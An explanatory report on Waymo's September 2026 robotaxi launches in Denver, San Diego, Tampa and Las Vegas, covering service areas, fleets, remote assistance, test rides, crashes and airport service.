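# Waymo's September 2026 launches in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas

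## Waymo and how it opens a new city

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with no human driver. It began offering rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, 2026, and in Las Vegas on September 14. Riders order a car through an app, as with Uber, and an empty car picks them up. The first three launches raised the number of cities where Waymo gives driverless rides to 14, according to the company's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

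Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Alphabet, Google's parent, made it a separate business in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Continues to Broaden US Robotaxi Footprint* (2025), and still holds a majority of it. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, or $110 billion without the new money. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) lists Dragoneer Investment Group, DST Global and Sequoia Capital as the lead investors and gives no figure for Alphabet's contribution. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put it at $13 billion. If that is right, the other investors put in about $3 billion, and most of the money behind the valuation came from Waymo's majority owner. Waymo raised the money to expand, and said it was laying the groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026.

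### How a driverless trip works

Waymo calls its combination of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver, and installs it in vehicles that other manufacturers build. In this report, "driverless" means that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving or taking over, which Waymo calls "fully autonomous". The driver-assistance features that carmakers sell to the public differ because they need a person behind the wheel who pays attention and can step in.

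Waymo starts in a new city by making a map. Employees drive sensor-equipped cars by hand down each street while laser sensors build a three-dimensional picture. Waymo turns that picture into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals, then tests it before sending it to the fleet, according to the company's public guide to its technology (Waymo, 2020). Waymo also encodes local traffic rules, such as San Francisco's 10-mile-an-hour limit for passing a stopped bus in marked zones. Because streets change, the cars compare the map with live sensor data as they drive and upload any differences for the rest of the fleet.

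Riders can start and end trips only inside the service area, the mapped zone that Waymo has opened. Its size in square miles is the usual measure of the robotaxis' coverage of a city.

As the car drives, its software repeats a series of steps that Waymo describes on its technology page. It works out the car's position by matching sensor data against the map, which also works in tunnels and between tall buildings, where GPS is unreliable. It identifies the objects around the car, including cyclists and temporary stop signs, and predicts several paths that each road user might take. Then it picks a lane, a speed and a steering movement. A second computer runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. The steering, brakes and power supply also have backups.

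When Waymo's software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who sees live video from the car and a 3D model of its surroundings. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly arranged traffic cones, where the worker confirms which lane they close. In harder cases the worker can request a particular lane or propose a path. The worker does not steer, because the software stays in control and can reject the suggestion or stop the car. A roadside crew sometimes has to retrieve a stopped car. As a partial exception, a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

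In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if none of them is ever idle, so remote driving cannot be the normal way of running the service. The figures don't show how often the cars need help. Waymo will not disclose that, and neither will six other companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about it in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

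Markey's report criticizes the whole industry and Waymo in particular. Half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad and need only a local driver's license. The company has two centers in the Philippines and others in Arizona and Michigan. Messages take about 250 milliseconds one way to reach the overseas staff, compared with 150 for those in the US. The delay seems the weaker complaint, since a lag matters less when answering a question than when steering, and the report concedes that no research has established a dangerous level for remote advice. A school-bus case is more troubling. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker supplied incorrect information. The car's software could have rejected that advice but did not.

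### The Ojai and the Jaguar

Waymo built up its service with the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV with the fifth-generation Waymo Driver. The September launches use the newer Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), which has the sixth generation. Waymo developed the four-seat electric minivan with Zeekr, an arm of the Chinese carmaker Geely, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported in May. Waymo adds the self-driving equipment at its own factory in Arizona. The van has a low step, a flat floor, three large screens and braille markings, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle*. It still has a steering wheel, and Waymo uses a sign to ask passengers not to touch it. The first public riders were selected customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, who rode free in exchange for feedback.

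Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones, with a range of up to 500 meters, according to Waymo (2024). Lidar measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off objects, so it works without daylight. Radar does the same with radio waves, also measures an object's speed, and works well in rain, fog and snow. The microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The Jaguar has 29 cameras. The new system needs fewer because each has a 17-megapixel sensor, Waymo (2026) said in February, when it announced the start of driverless operation with the new equipment. Cost was a large part of the reason for the reduction, because Waymo wants to build tens of thousands of these vehicles.

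Waymo's other motive for the new system was winter driving, which matters for Denver. Waymo says the older system handles extreme heat, fog, rain and hail. For the new one, engineers designed ways to keep every sensor clear in freezing weather, and they can change the cleaning equipment to suit colder cities. Lidar and radar are meant to fill in when snow or grime obscures a camera. Waymo (2025) wrote that the same system that navigates foggy San Francisco "can navigate snowy Denver". These claims are Waymo's own, and its Denver service, which opened on September 1, had not yet carried the public through a winter.

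### The stages of a launch

Waymo follows roughly the same steps in each new city. People first drive the cars by hand to make the map. Next the software drives while a safety driver, whom Waymo calls a "specialist", sits at the wheel ready to take over. Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli described this sequence in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025) and said testing there would begin downtown and spread outward. During these months the company compares the software's driving with an established baseline and adjusts it where local streets require. In Los Angeles, for example, hundreds of mannequins stand outside shops in the Fashion District, and the software could mistake them for pedestrians about to cross. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims that each new city needs fewer such adjustments than the last.

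Then the safety driver gets out. For a while only Waymo's employees, and sometimes their guests, ride in the driverless cars. After that come the first members of the public, whom Waymo lets in gradually from a list of people who have signed up in the app. These are the invited riders. In the last stage the service is open to everyone, and anybody with the app can order a car. (The Reuters summary that Claims Journal carried puts restricted public access before driverless rides. In the four September cities the cars were driverless first.)

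The invited stage can last for months and grow large. In Dallas it ran from February until August 4, 2026, by which time Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from its list (Waymo, 2026). Houston's also started in February, and the service opened to everyone on August 20, after carrying more than 100,000 riders, according to Waymo. Nashville's stage was much shorter, with invitations starting in April and the list dropped on June 25 (Waymo, 2026). The size of the first group is harder to know. Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026) reported that Bonelli declined to give that number when the city's first invitations went out in February.

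### The run-up in the four cities

Denver was the first of the four cities that Waymo announced. On September 2, 2025, Waymo (2025) said it would arrive there that fall with Jaguars and the Zeekr vans it later named Ojai. Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* that Waymo announced those three cities together on November 3 and that its cars began driving in all of them that day.

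Some commitments were firmer than others. Waymo (2025) told Las Vegas to expect rides starting the following summer, including on the Strip, and aimed to add the airport later. In San Diego, Waymo (2025) planned to start in 2026 but was still working to expand its permits. Waymo gave Detroit no date and did not launch there in September. Tampa's announcement came last, on November 20, when Waymo (2025) promised a fleet of Jaguars "in the coming days", and Tampa had the shortest wait of the four launch cities.

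| City | Waymo's announcement | First invited riders | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denver | September 2, 2025 | September 1, 2026 | 12 months |
| Las Vegas | November 3, 2025 | September 14, 2026 | a little over 10 months |
| San Diego | November 3, 2025 | September 1, 2026 | 10 months |
| Tampa | November 20, 2025 | September 1, 2026 | a little over 9 months |

The four cities reached the employee stage at about the same time. On July 8, 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it would "soon" begin driving in all of them without a specialist behind the wheel, at first for employees only. When The Colorado Sun (2026) asked when the public could ride, a spokesperson said "later this year". Public service began eight weeks after the announcement. In the meantime, Chuang (2026) took a test ride on August 18 and reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that dozens of Ojais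 were carrying employees around Denver and often driving with nobody inside.

Some outlets headlined the July notice as a public launch. In *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, Alvarez (2026) reported that driverless rides had started on July 8, and explained only in the text that employees would ride before the public. Las Vegas residents still could not get a ride in mid-August, when Waymo announced a partnership with the Raiders, the city's football team, and invited fans to use the app to "express interest" in being among the first.

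The September coverage was similarly unclear about the next stage. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* said "now anyone can hail a ride", a few lines after reporting that Waymo would let people in gradually. Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* had a similarly broad headline, but its text was more careful. For Las Vegas, the Reuters report in KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* first mentioned rides for "the general public" but later described invitations and a few dozen vehicles.

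In all four cities, "open to the public" meant that riders no longer had to work for Waymo but did need an invitation. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in each of Denver, San Diego and Tampa before September 1, and residents who downloaded the app that day joined the same list. In Nashville, Houston and Dallas, Waymo took two to six months to go from the first invitations to service for everyone. At that pace, the September cities would open to everyone between November 2026 and March 2027.

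## The September 1 launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa

Waymo's first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa rode on Tuesday, September 1, 2026. Business Observer's *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa* (2026) gives that full date for Tampa, and Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, dated September 2, also says rides started on Tuesday. Electrek put the openings on Monday. Axios first said the Denver launch would be on Wednesday, then changed the date after hearing from Waymo, according to the editor's note on its *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026).

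In its announcement, Waymo repeated its claim of 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers but did not give service boundaries, fleet sizes or fares. Much of the post consists of endorsements, most of them general. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, spoke of cleaner air, and Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, spoke of another way to get around. Julia Cardenas, who is blind and leads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, was more specific, saying that ordinary ride-hailing makes her anxious because a driver might turn away a passenger with a dog.

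The numbers below come from local newsrooms, which mostly got them from Waymo's spokespeople and maps, so two outlets reporting the same number don't independently confirm it. This is more of a problem for the fleet sizes, which nobody outside the company seems to have counted, than for the service boundaries, which any rider can check in the app.

| | Denver | San Diego | Tampa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
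| Service area at launch | 60 square miles | about 50 square miles | nearly 50 square miles |
| Cars | "dozens" of Ojais | Ojais, no number published | probably Ojais, no number published |
| Airport rides at launch | no | no | none announced |
| Freeways at launch | no | no | not published |
| Fares | "comparable" to rivals, no rates published | not published | not published |
| People signed up | tens of thousands | tens of thousands | tens of thousands |
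| Open to everyone | not by the end of October | October 14 | October 14 |

None of the three areas covers a whole city, let alone its suburbs. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) acknowledges that Waymo's critics like to point this out.

### Denver

Denver's service area surrounds downtown. According to Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, it runs from the University of Denver in the south to the junction of Interstate 25 and U.S. 36. Its jagged western edge reaches parts of Sheridan Boulevard. Its eastern edge is near the Central Park neighborhood, though Axios put it at City Park, which is closer to downtown. Riders can get to Capitol Hill, Cherry Creek, the RiNo district and the stadiums of the city's football, baseball, basketball and hockey teams.

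The size of the area is also a little uncertain. Two weeks before the launch, Waymo's Bonelli told Chuang it was about 50 square miles. Prentzel later put it at 60, with nearly the same boundaries Chuang had described. Waymo may have filled in gaps within the area, or Bonelli may have been giving the company's usual starting size. He said in the same interview that Waymo usually opens a city with about 50 square miles, covering most of downtown and the surrounding neighborhoods, and expands from there. Its Phoenix service area has reached 350 square miles.

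Prentzel wrote that the cars cover most of Denver. This is true only if the airport is excluded, since it takes up roughly a third of the city's area of about 155 square miles. The service area had grown quickly since July, when only employees could ride and Waymo limited driverless trips to certain neighborhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek, according to Westword, a Denver weekly.

Waymo said only that "dozens" of cars would serve the public. Chuang had heard "couple dozen" in August. The company plans to have hundreds in Colorado eventually. *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would add cars as use grew, to avoid filling the streets with empty robotaxis.

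A fleet of that size helps explain why Waymo admitted riders by invitation instead of all at once. Chuang's figures of 3,500 cars and half a million rides a week nationwide work out to about 140 rides per car. At that rate, if Denver had 50 cars, they would give about 7,000 rides a week. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000 people, so each could have had, on average, at most about one ride every three weeks. People could also pay for Waymo Premier, a subscription that the company introduced in June at $29.99 a month and that includes early access in new cities.

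Fares vary with demand and the time of day. Waymo described them as comparable to those of other ride-hailing services, and the app shows an estimate before the trip. Riders don't tip. The service runs 24 hours a day, and riders can schedule a pickup up to an hour ahead, according to Metzger.

Denver International Airport is about 25 miles from downtown and well outside the service area. To serve it, Waymo needs an airport permit and has to register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. Waymo and the airport were in talks at the time of the launch but had set no date. Waymo also kept its Denver cars off freeways at first, which would make airport trips slow even with a permit. The company told Metzger that it planned to add airport service and freeway driving within months of launching. A year earlier, The Colorado Sun (2025) had correctly predicted that airport service would start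 later than the first public rides.

Westword reported that Waymo had originally aimed to launch in Denver "early in 2026", which would make the launch at least several months late. But The Colorado Sun, writing in the same month as that estimate, found that the company had committed only to launching in 2026.

### San Diego

The San Diego service area covers about 50 square miles, from Logan Heights to Pacific Beach and from Sunset Cliffs to Normal Heights, according to the television station KGTV. Less than two weeks earlier, Times of San Diego (2026) had put it at about 40 square miles, running along the coast from Pacific Beach to most of Point Loma and inland through Mission Valley and downtown, with Barrio Logan at its southern end. The two outlines overlap almost entirely, so the difference could be due to late additions at the edges or to rounding.

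The Times reported that Waymo planned no airport or freeway rides for the early period. Distance can't explain the lack of airport rides, since San Diego's airport lies between downtown and Point Loma, and the cars serve both.

KGTV reported that the fleet would include Ojais, but neither the station, Waymo nor the Times gave a number. KGTV put the sign-up list at "thousands," while Waymo claimed tens of thousands in each city. Waymo's figure is probably more accurate because the list is its own, but signing up is free and doesn't commit anyone to riding.

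Waymo announced California's approval of the service on August 14, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), less than three weeks before the first public trips. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp had told the Times that invitations would go out "likely by the end of the summer".

### Tampa

Waymo's service area in Tampa covers nearly 50 square miles and includes Hyde Park, Westshore, Water Street and Ybor City, according to FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*. Riders can reach the Florida Aquarium, the food hall at Armature Works, the football stadium, the hockey arena and Steinbrenner Field, a baseball park. Tampa's airport adjoins Westshore, but neither Waymo nor FOX 13 listed it as a destination or mentioned freeways, fares or the number of cars.

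Waymo probably opened in Tampa with Ojais, its Zeekr-built vans, perhaps alongside some Jaguars. Its marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, said that the launches in all three cities would bring riders the company's "newest vehicle platform", which is the Ojai. However, Waymo began its Tampa preparations with Jaguars, and Electrek mentioned the vans only for Denver and San Diego.

Unlike Denver and San Diego, Tampa already had a competing robotaxi service, which Tesla had started in July. Waymo was also testing across the bay in Pinellas County and hoped to expand to St. Petersburg.

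### What reporters found on their rides

Most of the published test rides took place in August, before the public could order a car. In Denver, Metzger and Chuang both rode on August 18, and Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes a ride on another day that month. All three rides went from Alamo Placita Park to the Washington Park area and back. Waymo arranged the trips and chose Metzger's route, which took about 20 minutes. The television station Denver7 also rode with Bonelli before the launch, and the Times of San Diego reporter rode with Karp on August 20.

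The driving impressed all of them, and caution was its most noticeable feature. Chuang's ride was smooth but felt slow, because the car kept to the speed limit and came to a complete stop at every stop sign. Metzger's car slowed well below the limit when it passed people standing beside the road, and moved partly over a dashed lane line to leave room for someone getting into a parked car. Frequent braking made the ride a bit jerky at times, though Metzger thought it was no worse than riding with an average human driver.

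During Axios' ride, another car left the Waymo stranded in an intersection as the light turned red, and the Waymo checked behind it and backed up behind the line. Later it stopped for a woman who seemed about to cross where there was no crosswalk. She waved it on twice, but it stayed put, with cars in the other direction also waiting, until she threw up her hands and crossed. Most human drivers would have understood the wave. Waiting was a safe mistake, but a car that can't interpret a wave will sometimes delay the traffic behind it.

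Only Denver7's trip had a real detour, because tree trimmers were blocking a side street. The car can ask Waymo's remote staff for help in this situation. Bonelli said the suggestion was a three-point turn, and the car went back the way it had come and continued to its destination. Remote assistance is supposed to work this way, although the station didn't report how long it took.

In San Diego, the car braked quickly in Balboa Park when a man suddenly entered a crosswalk. The Times reporter wrote that this could count as a success or a near miss, and that human drivers in the park regularly have to do the same. When the reporter fumbled with a seat belt, the car stopped until the belt was on. When the reporter and Karp sat talking after the ride, a person asked over the speakers whether everything was all right. Chuang got a similar call in Denver.

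Metzger had more trouble with the extras than with the driving. The Ojai's Google Gemini assistant suggested coffee shops but failed to play music on request. Metzger pointed out that a passenger who needs help getting in, or with bags, would struggle in a driverless car. That complicates the endorsements from disability groups, because Cardenas no longer has to worry about a driver refusing a dog, but other riders may lose the help they had getting a wheelchair into the trunk.

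The first riders FOX 13 quoted in Tampa were enthusiastic. Paula Sofia Gomez, who leads a Hispanic professional women's association, called the ride "really smooth". Scott Young, board chair of a local organization for people with low vision, called it "absolutely awesome". Waymo later quoted Young in an announcement, so he may not be a typical customer.

These accounts are good evidence for what a ride is like and how the software handled a few situations, but they provide little evidence about reliability. Even if one trip in 50 went badly wrong, a terrible record for a taxi service, five demonstration rides would all go well about 90% of the time. The Axios reporter made a similar point about judging Waymo from one short, company-arranged trip. None of the five August reports gives a waiting time, which is one of the first things a regular customer would want to know. *Waymo has arrived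 in Denver* (Paterson, 2026) is a later account, published by the public radio station KUNC on September 25, when Denver residents could already order rides themselves.

In August, a Waymo got stuck in the middle of Colfax Avenue, a major Denver street, among traffic cones and lane closures. Later that month, a driver hit a Waymo from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian, and the driver was cited for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Axios described what is probably the same crash as a chain reaction that pushed another vehicle into a stopped Waymo. The Colfax incident seems to reveal more about the software, because nobody else caused it and Waymo's cars are known to struggle in construction zones.

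### From September to December

San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14, six weeks after the first invitations, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). This was faster than in Nashville, Houston or Dallas. San Antonio also opened to everyone that day, but people there had been waiting since February. The invited stage evidently varies too much in length for earlier launches to be a good guide to later ones.

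Waymo said it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa together, but it published no separate count for San Diego or Tampa. Service in San Antonio had been running for about eight months and could account for a large part of the total, so it is hard to estimate use in the two newer cities from the combined figure.

On October 27, Waymo (2026) announced that over the following week it would extend its San Diego service area north from Pacific Beach to La Jolla, the next stretch of coast. The extension was part of an expansion in five cities, which did not include Tampa. Waymo gave only a combined figure for the five cities.

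Waymo left Denver out of the October 14 opening, and at the end of October it was the only one of the three cities where riders still needed an invitation. Its status since then is less certain. Waymo gave no reason for the difference. The weather is an obvious possibility, since a company that expects trouble with snow might prefer to limit the number of riders, but this is a guess.

Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) called Denver the trickiest of the cities where Waymo was testing, because of its winter roads. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) cited the company's years of winter experience in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. Its cars were also in Denver during the winter of 2025–26, but Mitchell's *Reader* (2026), a selection of comments from Westword's audience, included the objection that it hadn't been a real winter. The cars began driving there without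 a safety driver only in the summer of 2026, so this season's snow is the first they have to handle in Denver on their own.

Even with clear sensors, a car needs much longer to stop on ice. Waymo told Denver7 that its cars can detect snow, slush or ice and adjust how they drive. Denver usually gets its first snow in October, but there seems to be no published account of how the robotaxis performed in it in 2026.

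## The September 14 launch in Las Vegas

Waymo began carrying invited riders in Las Vegas on Monday, September 14, 2026, after opening in the other three cities on September 1. It started with "a few dozen" cars and plans to add more, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 people had registered interest. Waymo had claimed tens of thousands for each of the other three cities.

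At Waymo's national average of about 140 rides per car per week, 40 cars would give 5,600 rides a week. Giving everyone on the waiting list one ride would take about 18 weeks, or until the middle of January 2027. The wait may be shorter, because some of the people who signed up presumably live elsewhere and want a car only when they visit.

Invitations work poorly for tourists, since someone staying three nights may go home before receiving one. Waymo had always meant to carry tourists. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Here's when Waymo plans to launch Las Vegas autonomous ride-hailing service* described a plan for "locals and visitors alike". When Waymo announced the service in November 2025, it cited the area's more than 40 million visitors a year.

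Most of the cars are Ojais and the rest are Jaguars, according to Carscoops' *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers* (2026). Popa wrote that Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego were the first cities where Ojais made up the majority. Tampa's absence from that list suggests Jaguars made up at least half its fleet. Las Vegas riders may get either generation of the Waymo Driver. In October, Waymo named Las Vegas one of the first three cities for a silver Ojai with leatherette seats, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger.

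The launch was roughly on schedule. Waymo had promised rides "beginning next summer", and September 14 was eight days before the end of summer by the calendar. In July, when only employees were about to start riding, Waymo still gave no specific timeline for the public, Quartz (2026) reported. As planned, Waymo used a mixed fleet, which KTNV's *Waymo expands robotaxi services to Las Vegas* had described in advance, and served the Strip from the first day. Waymo had said only that it was working to serve the airport "eventually", and it began doing so five weeks after opening.

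### Where the cars go

The service area runs from Boulder Junction in the south up the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester. It covers 24 square miles, according to Waymo's October 21 announcement of airport service. Early reports omitted the word "square". Zoltek (2026), in *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*, gave the size as "24 miles", and Popa gave it as "nearly 24 miles".

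The Las Vegas service area is about half of Waymo's usual starting size. A small area has an advantage when cars are scarce. If Las Vegas had 40 cars and Denver 50, Las Vegas would have twice as many per square mile, so an empty car would usually be closer to the rider.

Waymo described the area by its edges, so the status of some places is an inference from where they stand.

| Place | Inside the service area? | Reason |
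| --- | --- | --- |
| Strip resorts from Mandalay Bay to the Sahara | yes | between the published northern and southern edges |
| Allegiant Stadium | yes | Waymo has its own pickup area there |
| Las Vegas Convention Center | probably | in Winchester, close to the Strip |
| Harry Reid International Airport | since October 21 | Waymo added it as a destination |
| The Strat, the Arts District and Fremont Street | probably not | north of Sahara Avenue |
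| Summerlin, Henderson and North Las Vegas | no | well beyond the published edges |

The only real conflict between sources is whether the service area includes downtown, the older casino district around Fremont Street. McCarthy wrote in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* on October 22 that it does, which is hard to reconcile with a northern edge at Sahara Avenue. Waymo could have extended the area after the launch, but it gave the size as 24 square miles the day before McCarthy's article, so a mistake in the article is more likely.

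Sahara Avenue is also roughly where the City of Las Vegas begins. The Strip lies south of it, in unincorporated Clark County. If the published boundaries are right, Waymo's service hardly enters the city, and for now most of the streets it covers are the county's. The mayor of Las Vegas, Shelley Berkley, welcomed the service in a statement printed by Carscoops, saying it "brings technology directly to our municipal streets".

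In November 2025, Waymo pitched its Las Vegas service to tourists and to residents who wanted a reliable way to get to work and run errands. The service area suits tourists better. Many residents work on the Strip, but Waymo serves about 6% of the valley's built-up area, which covers more than 400 square miles. A hotel employee who lives in Henderson can't take a Waymo to work. Waymo plans to serve more of the region but has given no dates.

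Neither Waymo's announcements nor the launch coverage mentions freeways. Waymo kept its cars off them at first in Denver and San Diego, so it probably did the same in Las Vegas. Interstate 15 runs alongside the Strip, but cars can still cross it on ordinary streets to reach the stadium or Spring Valley. Avoiding the freeway would add the most time to a trip along the whole length of the Strip on a busy evening, when Interstate 15 can be much faster.

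### Driving and stopping on the Strip

Before the launch, Waymo said that Las Vegas was unique but that its "driving dynamics are familiar" from other cities. Carscoops was more concerned, citing flashing lights, crowds and wild drivers that can distract experienced motorists. The lights may matter less than they seem to, because a computer doesn't get distracted the way a person does. The crowds are a harder problem. Footbridges carry pedestrians over the biggest intersections, but people still walk across resort driveway entrances at all hours, and some of them have been drinking.

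Waymo's cars were cautious around pedestrians in Denver, and the same caution could cause delays in these spots. Pedestrians may cross a busy resort driveway without a break. A human driver creeps forward until someone lets the car through, but a robotaxi that waits for a clear gap could wait a long time and hold up the cars behind it. No published ride account shows how often this happens in Las Vegas.

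Picking people up at the big resorts also differs from doing so on an ordinary city street, because the resorts stand back from the road and their entrances, driveways and garages are private property. Ride-hailing customers usually meet their cars in marked zones there. To use these zones, a robotaxi company needs the owner's cooperation as well as the right to drive on public roads. When Motional, a robotaxi developer that Hyundai controls, started a Las Vegas service with Uber in March, its pickup points included the rideshare zones at Resorts World and Encore, while downtown its cars stopped at the curb (Motional, 2026).

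A badly chosen pickup point matters more at a Las Vegas resort than in a residential neighborhood. Two doors of the same resort can be a ten-minute walk apart, and in July the temperature may be above 100 degrees. A human driver can phone the passenger and agree on another door, but a Waymo rider has to find the point shown in the app.

Heat is probably one of the smaller difficulties for the cars themselves. Waymo has operated for years in Phoenix, which is at least as hot, and it planned its employee rides in Las Vegas for July and August. The public service opened in mid-September, after the worst of the summer, so passengers don't yet know how well the cabins stay cool on the hottest afternoons.

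Waymo also presented the launch as a safety measure. It called Nevada the sixth most dangerous state for driving and wrote that Las Vegas contributes 43% of the state's collisions. That share is difficult to interpret because Waymo didn't specify whether "Las Vegas" meant the city or the metropolitan area. It would be very high for the city, which has about a fifth of the state's people, but lower than the metropolitan area's share of the population, since almost three-quarters of Nevadans live in Clark County. Most of Waymo's service area is outside the city.

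At least one serious crash preceded the public launch. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, about a crash one morning in July 2026. An Ojai was slowing for a stop sign with its right turn signal on when an SUV came up behind it, moved to the right and struck the Ojai's rear right side. The SUV then hit a utility pole, traveled backwards and struck the Ojai again. Both people in the SUV were taken to a hospital, the driver with serious injuries.

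The Waymo was driving itself at the time. From this account, the SUV's driver seems to have caused the crash, perhaps by trying to pass on the right when the car ahead was about to turn right. But the account is Waymo's, and the public version omits the exact date and street names. It also doesn't establish whether a safety driver was in the Waymo, which would have been possible in early July.

The local website Secret Las Vegas reported before the launch that Waymo was training first responders while seeking the state permit it needed to charge for rides. Police and fire crews need to know how to deal with a car with no driver, and on the Strip they may have to do so in a crowd.

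### The stadium and The Venetian

Waymo's agreement with the Raiders and their home venue, Allegiant Stadium, partly solves the pickup problem at one large venue. The agreement, which Waymo (2026) announced on August 13, gives riders a dedicated pickup and drop-off area, with signs to guide them, at games, concerts and other major events. One rider at every home game gets a VIP upgrade, and a "Kickoff Kid" program gives local children a chance to step onto the field. Waymo called the agreement the first partnership between a professional football team and an autonomous vehicle company.

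The announcement included no discount and no promise that fans would get off the waiting list sooner.

The reserved area is the valuable part of the agreement, since finding a car after a game is the usual trouble with ride-hailing at a stadium. But a few dozen cars can't carry many of the fans, so at the present fleet size the agreement does more for Waymo's publicity than for the traffic around the stadium. If Waymo sent 40 cars, and each carried four people per trip and made three trips in the hour after a game, which would be quick in that traffic, they would move 480 people. That is less than 1% of the roughly 65,000 people Allegiant Stadium holds, and it would leave no cars for anyone else in Las Vegas.

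Waymo also has an agreement with The Venetian, a large resort near the middle of the Strip. Popa mentioned it at the launch and Waymo listed it again in October, but neither said what guests receive. A reserved pickup area would be the most useful benefit, for the same reason as at the stadium, but it is unclear whether the agreement includes one.

### Airport trips

On October 21, Waymo began taking riders to and from Harry Reid International Airport, which is just east of the Strip's southern end. It picks up and drops off riders in zones for autonomous vehicles on Level Zero, the ground level, at Terminals 1 and 3. From there, riders can go anywhere in the 24-square-mile service area.

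Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had started serving the airport about seven weeks earlier. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) is dated September 3. Zoox drops departing passengers at Terminal 1 next to the check-in area, according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers*, whereas Waymo drops them on the ground level and they have to make their own way up. Waymo can take arriving passengers to any address in its area, while KTNV listed Zoox's destinations as several Strip resorts, the Convention Center and the Sphere, an entertainment venue.

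Waymo opened airport service only to "current Waymo riders in Las Vegas" and said it would gradually admit more people before opening to everyone. McCarthy, who was writing for travel agents, left out this restriction, though clients landing in Las Vegas would need to know it. It is also unclear from the wording whether a visitor who already uses Waymo at home, such as a regular customer from Phoenix, counts as a current rider in Las Vegas or needs a separate invitation.

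Even with that limit, adding the airport makes the service much more useful. Before October 21, invited visitors could ride between the Strip's resorts but had to get there from the airport another way. The airport trip is also short enough to make on ordinary streets, unlike the one to Denver's airport.

### From October to December

Las Vegas was not among the cities that Waymo opened to everyone on October 14, or the five where it announced larger service areas on October 27, so at the end of October its service was still limited to invited riders, as Denver's was. That alone isn't a sign of trouble, since the length of the invited stage has varied a lot between cities. Waymo had many people on the list and few cars at the start, which gave it an obvious reason to wait for more vehicles.

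On December 2, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Motional, a competitor of Waymo, had begun carrying Uber's customers in driverless cars.

The biggest traffic event of the fall was the Formula 1 Las Vegas Grand Prix in November. Its circuit includes part of the Strip and nearby streets, within or close to the middle of Waymo's service area. Organizers close these streets to ordinary traffic for the sessions. Waymo didn't mention any plans for the race in its October announcements. A robotaxi can follow a detour if the company marks the closures in advance, but it is harder to handle closures that change from hour to hour, with police directing traffic by hand, and the jams that build up around them.

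Dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in such a jam in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, and Waymo said a vehicle caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody reported injuries.

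This happened in San Francisco, one of Waymo's most established cities, so experience alone did not prevent it. In Las Vegas, a smaller fleet would mean fewer cars that could block a road, and Waymo could keep them away from the worst streets or charge them beforehand. New Year's Eve will be another test, because the Strip normally closes to cars for a fireworks show and hundreds of thousands of people then try to leave at about the same time.

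## Nevada's rules for driverless ride services

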